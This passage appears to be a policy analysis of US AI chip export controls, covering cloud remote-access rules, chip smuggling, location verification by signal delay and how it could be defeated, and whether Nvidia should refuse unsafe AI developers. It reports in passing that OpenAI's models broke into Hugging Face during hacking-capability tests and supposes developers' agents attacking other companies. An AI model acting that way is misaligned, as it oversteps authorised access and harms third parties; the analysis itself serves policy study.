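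BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls", but WilmerHale doubts that current law supports all of it. BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access through the cloud, and Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale takes that campaign as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law.

BIS's legal case looks strongest when a supplier is about to ship new chips, since export rules have long depended on what a buyer will do with a product. It looks weaker when an operator that already has its chips signs a new tenant, because no chips move and the operator may never have dealt with an American company. BIS relies on treating the change of use as a transfer. A court might accept that, but a tenant using a chip over a network is quite different from what "transfer" usually means.

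BIS also says that an existing rule already required a licence for older deals in which a restricted company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals contestable, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before making a report. If BIS is right, some operators that relied on its earlier advice may have been violating the rules for years.

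### What the AI Diffusion Rule asked of data centres

The new rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped how much computing power many countries could receive. BIS announced in May 2025, before most of its requirements applied, that it would not enforce the rule.

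Under the Diffusion Rule, a data-centre company could apply for approval as a validated end user instead of getting a licence for each shipment. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds of approval. A universal approval let a company from the United States or certain allied countries build data centres in most of the world, while a national approval covered specified places and amounts. Companies with a universal approval had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries. They also had to give BIS 60 days' notice of planned data centres in new countries, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile.

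Approval also came with conditions on security, access and reporting. BIS recognised that one company may own a data centre while others guard it, own its chips, protect its software and use its computing power. The Diffusion Rule therefore focused more on where chips were and how well companies protected them. It exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, which is more than twice the threshold in the new rule.

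The November rule is better suited to finding Chinese tenants in a foreign data centre, because it directly requires disclosure of their identity. It does less to protect frontier developers that rent space abroad, because it has no equivalent of the security conditions for validated data centres and removes a planned export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. A developer that wants a foreign operator to meet a particular security standard has to put it in the contract.

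### How much smuggling there is

These checks can't reach chips that have been smuggled into China, and nobody knows how many there are. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 H100s would be about 13 times the new rental threshold. Across the estimated range, smuggling could be anything from a modest gap in the export controls to one of the main ways China gets advanced chips.

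The estimate is for 2024, so it cannot show whether enforcement has improved since then. It also covers only chips that physically reached China, so it excludes chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, for example, even though the company may get the same work done with them.

A criminal case shows how smugglers might defeat a supplier's checks. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server builder Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The indictment did not charge Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group ordered the servers through a company in South-East Asia and set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If the allegations are true, an inspector could have visited the site and counted the machines without detecting the diversion.

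### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

The best-known case testing a chip maker's duties involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that used Nvidia's chips. US officials suspect it may have broken export controls. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list the following month. On 23 November 2026, the US government added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its public list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

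Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about the case before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had complied with export controls and never knowingly diverted its products. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

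Huang blamed the length of the supply chain, telling the senators, "It's somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer." The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that he pointed to the computer makers and cloud providers that handle the chips after Nvidia sells them. That is a fair point about many of Nvidia's sales.

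But it is a weaker defence in Megaspeed's case than for an unknown buyer several resales away. Huang testified that he met a Megaspeed executive in late 2023 at a dinner Nvidia held for new cloud customers. He also said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the no-sale list after some of Nvidia's shipment inspections were blocked. Nvidia therefore knew the customer, tried to inspect its shipments and could stop selling to it.

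Whether Nvidia should have stopped selling earlier is harder to judge. Huang said he learned of the government's investigation sometime in 2024, at least five months before Nvidia stopped. An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, and a supplier that dropped every customer under investigation would punish some innocent ones. Still, Nvidia could have paused new shipments until it had finished its inspections. It decided to stop a month after investigators asked for the sales records, which suggests that their request may have contributed to the decision, along with the blocked inspections.

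Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying about the case. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), she said he had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, although some had reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Huang defended his earlier statements and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Even an accurate count shows only where chips are on the day of the visit, not who uses them over the network or where they go next.

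Under the new rule, Nvidia's direct customers would have faced more of these questions before shipping. Singapore is one of the five countries, so a supplier would have needed a licence for each delivery to a non-American company there. BIS would then have decided whether to approve sales to a company that its own department was investigating. For sales to other countries, if a data centre refused to identify its customers, the supplier would now be presumed to have known of a prohibited use.

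A licence requirement helps only if the government acts on what it knows. At least five months passed between the start of the investigation and Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, and another 17 months passed before the Entity List entry. During those 17 months, Nvidia's no-sale list bound only Nvidia. A distributor with servers in stock might not have known about the decision, and any other supplier could have reached its own conclusion about Megaspeed.

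Warren also alleged that the Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports and reportedly silenced officials who were investigating Megaspeed. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee wants to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and has authorised a subpoena if he does not appear on 17 December. If Warren's allegation is true, the government would bear more of the blame and Nvidia's checks less.

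### Who at Nvidia can stop a sale

Chip makers should also know whether their own executives have personal relationships with customers. An executive with such a relationship has a conflict of interest, even if it never influences a sale. The people who decide whether to sell to that customer should know about the conflict before they decide.

At the hearing, Huang said that Nvidia would strengthen its security procedures and that its chief security officer would report directly to him, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Think You Sold Out Your Country'* (2026). Direct reporting could help the security chief get a quick decision when a salesperson resists dropping a large customer. But it is an odd remedy for this case, because the chief executive had the undisclosed conflict. A security chief who reports only to Huang would have to raise concerns about Huang's business contacts with Huang himself.

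A direct line to the board would fix that problem. The board would also need to hear about large customers on the no-sale list and about executives' personal ties to customers. The general counsel stopped sales to Megaspeed, so moving the chief security officer may not change who makes such decisions. According to the Korea Times, Teter's separate testimony the day before the hearing contradicted Huang's, so a written record of such decisions is more important.

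Nvidia has reportedly also drawn up a list of approved buyers in Asia. Such a list requires suppliers to check customers before the first sale, whereas a no-sale list blocks customers only once they look suspicious. It would work best if server builders and distributors had to use it too. Its main weakness is that approved buyers can still resell their chips or rent them to someone else, so suppliers would have to repeat their checks after approval and might combine them with technical evidence of where the chips are.

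A large supplier could also use such a list to favour some customers. If Nvidia kept a small cloud company off the list for commercial reasons, that company might have few other places to buy chips. Published criteria and a way to appeal would reduce that risk. The export rules cover who a customer is and what it does for restricted companies, but not whether it develops AI safely.

### What Congress could change

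The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute over BIS's authority by giving the government clear power to control access to chips through the cloud. A court would then have less reason to strike down the November rule. The Act would not by itself help an operator identify who controls a shell company or count the tenants at two linked sites.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block certain sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. It mainly targets sales that the government has approved, such as exports of H200s. The Korea Times reports bipartisan support for both this bill and the Chip Security Act, which concerns checking where chips are after they are sold.

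Supporters of tighter controls also hope to use the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Warren said that lawmakers tried to include new restrictions in last year's bill, but that Huang successfully lobbied against them. She told the committee that supporters were working to pass the measures this year. They have only until early January 2027, when a new Congress begins and any bill that has not passed must be reintroduced.

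## Can chip makers verify where their chips are?

A supplier can learn from customer checks where a chip is supposed to go. To find out whether it stayed there, someone has to visit the data centre, trust the owner's word or get evidence from the chip itself. Advanced AI chips can provide this evidence by sending signed replies to a server at a known location. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time limits how far away it can be, because signals take time to travel. This is often enough to show that a chip is not in China, as long as its secret key has not leaked. The method cannot show where a chip is if it is offline or does not reply.

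### How signal delay limits distance

Suppose a chip maker sells a chip to a data centre in Singapore. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place nearby, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its factory key, as it does for attestation, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

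The chip cannot be farther away than a signal could travel in half that time:

maximum distance = highest signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 8 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal took at most 4 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 800 km. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because radio links are faster than fibre, and this raises the limit to 1,200 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, a round trip of more than 17 milliseconds even at that speed, so the chip can't be there.

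The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away than it is. But no one can make a signal travel faster than light, so changing the timing alone cannot make a chip in Shenzhen seem to be in Singapore. Delaying the replies of a legally held chip only attracts suspicion.

The calculation gives only a maximum distance. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a chip there could also reply within 8 milliseconds. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, because each one places the chip within a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of this on a cloud server. The measurements ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations around the world, but left the true location and the other two false ones possible.

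Even when a chip is where its owner says it is, its replies are often slower than physics requires, because cables take detours, network equipment gets busy and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose the verifier accepts any reply from Singapore within 30 milliseconds, to avoid accusing honest owners with slow connections. A smuggler with a direct fibre line from Shenzhen could then pass, since the round trip takes about 26 milliseconds at fibre speed. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking chips over mobile networks, each extra millisecond the verifier allows lets an attacker place the chip about 100 km of fibre farther away.

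This problem can be large on mobile networks. On a standard 5G connection, honest round trips took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds. An attacker who left the antenna at the approved site and forwarded its messages to a chip 750 km away would add less than 1 millisecond to the median. In a simulation of a 5G service designed for short delays, the variation fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the check could reject every reply that came through a 300 km relay. A real network may not perform as well as the simulation.

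A verifier can avoid much of this by placing servers close to data centres and using the fastest of many replies. Verification is also harder near a border. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light, a chip in a data centre 150 km from China would have to reply within 1 millisecond, including the time it takes to sign, to rule out its being in Chinese territory.

### What could defeat the check

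The method assumes that the key never leaves the chip. If a smuggler in Shenzhen extracts it, a small computer in Singapore can use it to sign replies in the chip's place, and those replies will arrive in time. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. The fingerprint consists of tiny physical differences between chips of the same design. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but those tests do not show whether it would work for hundreds of thousands of chips or whether an attacker could imitate a fingerprint.

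Even without fingerprints, extracting a key from every chip takes a lot of extra work. A smuggler may find that worthwhile for a few chips but impractical for a shipment of 10,000.

The verifier also has to know where its own servers are. In the cloud test, one of 169 measuring points had the wrong registered location, and it reported a reply in under a millisecond, which would have been impossible from so far away. The researchers' method discarded it because it conflicted with the others, but an attacker who controlled several servers could cause more trouble. A chip maker or government would therefore need servers that the chips' owners cannot influence.

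Finally, location verification works only if the chip is switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that chips cannot respond to location checks during shipping and storage. This gap matters because investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor could relabel the boxes and send them to China before anyone has measured a response.

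A verifier would eventually notice that the chips had not come online, but they could be in China, in a warehouse or broken, and someone would have to ask the buyer which. The check is more useful if buyers must register their chips within a fixed time after delivery, because a missing registration then gives investigators a reason to visit.

Some legitimate data centres, such as those the draft SL5 standard calls for, also have no outside connection, so their chips' location could not be checked over the internet. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, says the Chip Security Act would allow periodic on-site audits of these data centres instead.

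### Inspections and sworn declarations

The main alternatives are to inspect the site or to have the owner swear that the chips are still there. Dummy servers, like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, can fool an inspector who only counts machines. Having each chip sign a cryptographic challenge on site would make the inspector much harder to fool.

A sworn declaration costs almost nothing and can cover chips that are offline. However, a smuggler who already falsifies shipping papers would probably lie in a declaration too. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Declarations are more useful against careless owners, and they make dishonest ones easier to prosecute.

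Signal checks appear cheap by comparison. IAPS researchers estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, Transformer reports. Together, the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. That could be too high, because a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers that Google already rents out. The estimate also doesn't cover what chip makers would spend investigating chips that fail the check.

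| Method | Cost | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Low for each chip once the servers exist | Chips that are online and run the necessary firmware | Hard to fake from far away unless the key leaks; cannot locate a silent chip |
| Site inspection | Staff and travel for every visit | The sites that inspectors choose, including offline ones | Strong on the day if inspectors test the chips; the chips can move afterwards |
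| Sworn declaration | Very low | Every owner that signs, including owners of offline chips | Depends on honesty and fear of prosecution |

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips electronically. It assessed each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the report with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a CSET interview.

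Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. The other methods, including satellite positioning, all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Satellite signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform the signal-based method in any scenario. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably be a signal-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

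This result is strong within the model, but the model depends on assumptions about how often smugglers would extract keys, keep chips offline or find other ways around the check. Running more scenarios does not replace data on real smugglers. Feldgoise himself said that signal checks have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He makes the modest and fairly safe prediction that they will give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs.

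The field evidence is more limited. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, reports that a small team of general software engineers completed the H100 demonstration in a few weeks. The demonstration shows that the basic technique works on chips already in use. A test against people trying to cheat, with thousands of chips in several countries, would provide much better evidence of whether the technique can catch smugglers.

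### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Republican Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version. As introduced, the bill would have given companies 180 days to equip exported AI chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Licence holders would have had to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or found outside its licensed location. The government would have added further protections later.

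The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that the bill requires location verification with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. The bill does not prescribe signal delay as the method. Companies could also use site inspections or sworn declarations, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review.

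That flexibility makes the bill easier to comply with but could also make it much weaker. If the Commerce Department accepts a declaration from any customer, a smuggler would choose that method. The department could instead require signal checks wherever a chip is online and allow declarations only with occasional inspections.

In early December, Congress was close to passing the bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate and House leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. Her sources said the three chip bills in the package had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century, and the final text had not yet come out.

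Eastland reports that the Act is set to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. The inventory monitoring option deserves attention once the text is public, because CSET found that inventory software is not secure enough. Monitoring chips also cannot prevent diversion by itself.

Senator Elizabeth Warren backs the bill, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House in January, said he would work to keep the chip measures in the defence bill. The White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Outside Congress, FDD Action (2026), a national-security advocacy group, supports the bill. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) also argues for it, though GeoComply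 sells location checks and could profit from the law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible, Infobae reports. In July 2025, it had joined the technology trade group TechNet and other industry bodies in asking for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. The groups warned that the measures could cost too much and still fail to achieve their goals.

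Foster, by contrast, said that when he discussed the requirements with Nvidia's representatives, they told him that of course the company could do it, but they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, and Foster did not ask the representatives why the company wasn't already doing it voluntarily.

Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, and a remark in a technical meeting is not a commitment. But according to Reuters, he is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood a basic answer. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia meant that it could add the feature and the association doubted it would withstand smugglers. The association also represents other chip makers, whose products may need more work. But Nvidia's later decision to require location software abroad makes it hard to argue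 that chip makers cannot verify location at all.

Another objection is that foreign governments and companies may distrust chips that report their location and buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier instead. China's regulator has already questioned Nvidia about tracking functions. A signal check reveals only a rough distance and none of the data on the chip, but customers may not believe that. CAIS Action Fund says that under the bill, companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Publishing the firmware's code would help by letting customers check what it sends.

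### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA (2026) presented it as a way for operators to monitor and optimise large numbers of chips. The operator installs a small program on its servers that reads data such as each chip's use, power draw, temperature and memory errors, and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the tool is free and that anyone can inspect the program's code.

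Fleet Intelligence also uses operating data and network delays to estimate where chips are. It supports attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It offers only monitoring for H100s and other Hopper chips, although H100s can also sign attestation reports.

The tool was optional at first, and Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. By early November 2026, however, cloud companies in South-East Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

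On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. They will use it in Commerce Department audits to show which chips they have and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers some overseas providers, so there may be exceptions. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery.

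Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is substantial for a tool that was optional for most of its first year, but Tavenner cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The enrolled chips are also probably not the most worrying ones, because smugglers have little reason to enrol theirs. The share of foreign neoclouds' chips that the tool covers would be more useful to know than the total.

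Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement to install the tool or what penalties a company would face for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It could stop selling to companies that refuse, which would be a serious threat to a neocloud, but it hasn't promised to. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the method it will use to verify locations in audits.

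The method matters because the agent runs on a machine the customer controls, so a dishonest customer could alter the agent or feed it false network measurements. The chip's signature would show that the chip is genuine, but it would show that the reported location is true only if the chip signs timed challenges from servers outside the customer's control. Nvidia could address much of this concern by publishing the method and letting outside researchers try to defeat it.

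### What to do about a chip in the wrong place

Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip over a network, so the November rule on remote access relies on customer checks instead. IAPS likewise separates checks on where chips are from checks on who gets access to them and for what purpose.

Finding a smuggled chip in China does not stop its holder from using it. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip, and the Chip Security Act would not require chip makers to disable one. The chip maker could refuse to sell more chips to the company that bought it, and the government could prosecute people within its reach. These steps may prevent the next shipment.

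In 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for keeping improperly licensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking, but he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

*5G CATS* proposes one way such a licence could work. The chip receives an execution lease, which permits it to run for a short time, and has to pass a location check to renew the lease. If it misses a check, it stops computing until it passes the next one. A separate statistical test uses the pattern of missed checks over time to distinguish a chip with a bad connection from one answering through a relay.

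A harsher design would erase a chip's key after one failed check, but this would also disable some chips that are where they should be. If such chips pass 99.9% of checks, about 100 out of 100,000 would fail each round and lose their keys. Under a lease, those chips could resume work after passing their next check, but even a brief pause could delay a training run that needs thousands of chips working in sync.

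A smuggled chip with a 30-day lease could work in China for up to a month, while one with a one-hour lease would stop within an hour. But with one-hour leases, a failure of the licensing service could shut down legitimate data centres around the world just as quickly.

An operating licence is therefore close to the remote off-switch that Nvidia's security chief has argued against, and much of his argument applies to it. Longer leases, several independent licensing servers and a rule that no single government or company can refuse a renewal would reduce the danger. They would also give smugglers more time and make it harder to shut down a chip that is in the wrong country.

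Chip makers would have to build the licence check into new chips so that owners cannot remove it. Chips already in use could at best get the check through a firmware update, which smugglers would have no reason to install.

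## Do chip makers answer for how safely customers use their chips?

In October 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether he would stop supplying chips to an irresponsible AI developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he answered, according to *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* in The Straits Times. He said Nvidia would talk to the company first. He also said that Nvidia's chips are general-purpose, that Nvidia doesn't run other people's companies, and that there is a limit to how far it judges what they do with its technology.

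His answer goes further than the export rules, which don't limit how many chips an American developer with careless safety practices can buy. Nvidia would be choosing to turn that developer away.

Huang did not say in the interview what would count as unsafe or who at Nvidia would decide. He thinks the current level of concern about AI is unwarranted and that young AI companies are going through growing pains, so he would probably cut off a customer only for something very serious. He called the question hypothetical three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that he did not consider the breach serious enough to cut OpenAI off.

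Without criteria, developers can't know what to avoid, and outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia has kept its word. Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* describes a procedure for identifying hazards in its own AI products, recommending ways to reduce them and estimating the remaining risk. Nvidia could ask its largest customers for a similar assessment, though it would have to rely heavily on their answers.

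### Why a chip maker might have to refuse

The case for a duty to refuse sales starts with the small number of suppliers. A frontier developer that lost access to Nvidia's chips would struggle to replace them quickly. If dozens of companies made suitable chips, a refusal would only move the sale to someone else. People often hold a company responsible for preventing a harm when few others could.

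Chip makers may also know the size and timing of a large new cluster before any regulator does, because a developer or its cloud operator has to order chips long before a training run starts.

Nvidia has already put one customer, Megaspeed, on its no-sale list, and it is making foreign neoclouds install software that reports where their chips are. Both decisions concern smuggling, but they show that Nvidia can attach conditions to a sale. Safety conditions could be much milder than refusing to sell. For example, Nvidia could require its largest customers to let outside evaluators test their models before release, or to report serious incidents to the companies they depend on.

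### What a refusal would achieve

If Nvidia had stopped supplying OpenAI after the July breach, the chips already in OpenAI's data centres would have kept working, and the tests could have continued the next day. The refusal would have affected OpenAI only when it needed more chips. OpenAI also rents computing power, so Nvidia would have had to persuade cloud operators not to rent to OpenAI, which means controlling the use of chips that Nvidia no longer owns.

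Nvidia could put pressure on a developer faster by withholding driver updates than by refusing to sell it chips. But those updates contain security fixes, so the developer's systems would become easier to break into. Refusing to supply a developer is therefore useless in an emergency, but it might influence one that is planning its next cluster.

Nvidia also can't learn much about a developer's safety from seeing its orders early, because careful and careless developers place much the same orders. OpenAI's orders would have shown how many chips it was getting, but not that it was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. To judge safety, a chip maker would need information from inside the developer and people who can evaluate it. It is therefore more reasonable to expect chip makers to demand outside reviews than to conduct the reviews themselves.

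A duty to refuse to supply unsafe customers would also give a private company power over who may build advanced AI. Nvidia might use that power badly even with good intentions, because its staff are experts in chips and software, not in weighing public safety against a customer's survival. A developer that lost its supply would need to be told why and be able to appeal to someone independent.

Competition law can also limit a chip maker's freedom to refuse customers. In the United States, a company acting alone can generally choose its customers, but a dominant company may break antitrust law if it refuses one to protect its monopoly. An agreement among competing suppliers to refuse the same customer is usually riskier. AI developers already face a similar problem, as a plaintiff has filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow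 AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026).

A refusal to sell to customers who use chips unsafely would work best if Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all joined it, but a joint refusal is also the most likely to end up in court. If Nvidia acts alone, its competitors can take the order. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that AMD has signed billion-dollar deals with several AI developers and cloud operators. A government rule that applied to every supplier would avoid both problems.

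Some developers don't need an outside chip maker's approval. Google designs its own processors with Broadcom and trains its models on them, so a refusal over safety would require its chip business to turn away its own AI researchers. OpenAI is moving in the same direction with Jalapeño, the chip it developed with Broadcom. Both companies still depend on foundries, but foundries know even less than Nvidia about how safely developers train their models.

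Amazon and Google also run clouds, and a cloud operator can suspend a customer within minutes, much faster than a chip maker's refusal to sell takes effect. Its service terms usually give it that right. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business suspended the social network Parler over posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, partly on competition grounds, and a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler's posts were public, whereas a cloud operator usually can't see what a developer is training. But if a developer's agents are attacking other companies from rented machines, the operator is in a far better position than the chip maker to stop them.

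### Nvidia's other interests

Nvidia has a conflict of interest in judging its customers. NDTV reports that it backs both Anthropic and OpenAI, so cutting off either one could reduce the value of Nvidia's investment, while cutting off one of their competitors could increase it. Even if Nvidia cut off a competitor purely for safety, that competitor would have good reason to doubt Nvidia's motive.

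US antitrust officials are examining how Nvidia treats its customers. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, citing a Reuters report from late October, says they have explored whether Nvidia unfairly gave larger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The investigation began under President Biden and does not show that Nvidia did anything wrong. But if Nvidia can use chip allocations to reward loyal customers, a vague safety policy could give it another reason to favour them.

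Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would give it a different responsibility. Nvidia announced the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026 and expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*.

Hugging Face is large enough for its policies to affect much of the industry. According to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*, Nvidia said when it announced the deal that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the platform, and that users had shared at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. The Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Huang has promised to keep the platform open to competitors'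 chips, clouds and models.

Nvidia can say that it doesn't see what customers do with its chips, but this excuse would be much weaker if it owned Hugging Face, which can read the files people upload, remove them and close accounts. Nvidia would then have to decide what to do about a model with dangerous abilities, including one from a competitor. Removing too little could contribute to harm, but removing too much would confirm the fears of the antitrust officials.

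Nvidia also opposes blanket government restrictions on open frontier models, which anyone can download. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, a July post about an industry group it started, the company argues that such restrictions would weaken cyber defence and leave everyone dependent on a few closed providers. Hugging Face's experience in July supports part of this argument, because its staff could investigate the breach only with an open model. But Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it would lose business if governments restricted those models.

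### Telling the government

A chip maker could tell the government what its chips make possible instead of deciding who may have them. In *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit*, an article in the national-security publication War on the Rocks, Barry (2026) argues that executives who build strategically important technology should be frank with the government about what the technology can do and which uses worry them. He calls this the "transmission function".

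His main example is J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, who chaired a Pentagon task force in 1976. Its report recommended controlling critical technologies instead of finished products, and Congress put much of it into the export law of 1979. Bucy's company sold these kinds of technology, but he was willing to explain on the record what they could do in an adversary's hands.

Barry contrasts Bucy with Huang. In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about 40 minutes of a two-hour interview asking Huang what responsibility a seller has if its chips help an adversary train AI with serious hacking abilities. Huang replied that China already had enough computing power to do what it wanted, and that giving up any part of the market there would damage American industry. Barry considers this position defensible and says it deserves a serious answer, but he objects that Huang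 never addressed the seller's responsibility.

Barry's example of failure is that companies in Japan and Norway sold eight advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union between 1982 and 1984. The machines could make quieter submarine propellers, and some in Congress estimated that restoring the US Navy's advantage would cost up to $30 billion. This is an awkward example of a lack of candour, because Toshiba Machine, the Japanese seller, told export officials that its machines were simpler ones. A habit of frank conversation between executives and officials would not necessarily have stopped a company willing to lie.

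Barry is writing about sales to a strategic adversary, so his argument does not automatically apply to an American developer with poor safety practices, but part of it carries over well. Nvidia knows how quickly its customers are expanding and what its next generation of chips will allow them to do. It could share this with officials without judging any customer, and let the government decide what to do. That would avoid much of the danger of giving one company power over its customers.

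Barry wants a formal structure, like the Cold War task forces, that would let officials compare accounts from several companies. Some conflicts of interest would remain. A chip maker could exaggerate the dangers of a competitor's product or play down those of its own. Customers would also worry that Nvidia was passing their plans to officials, who might leak them.

### How Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform works

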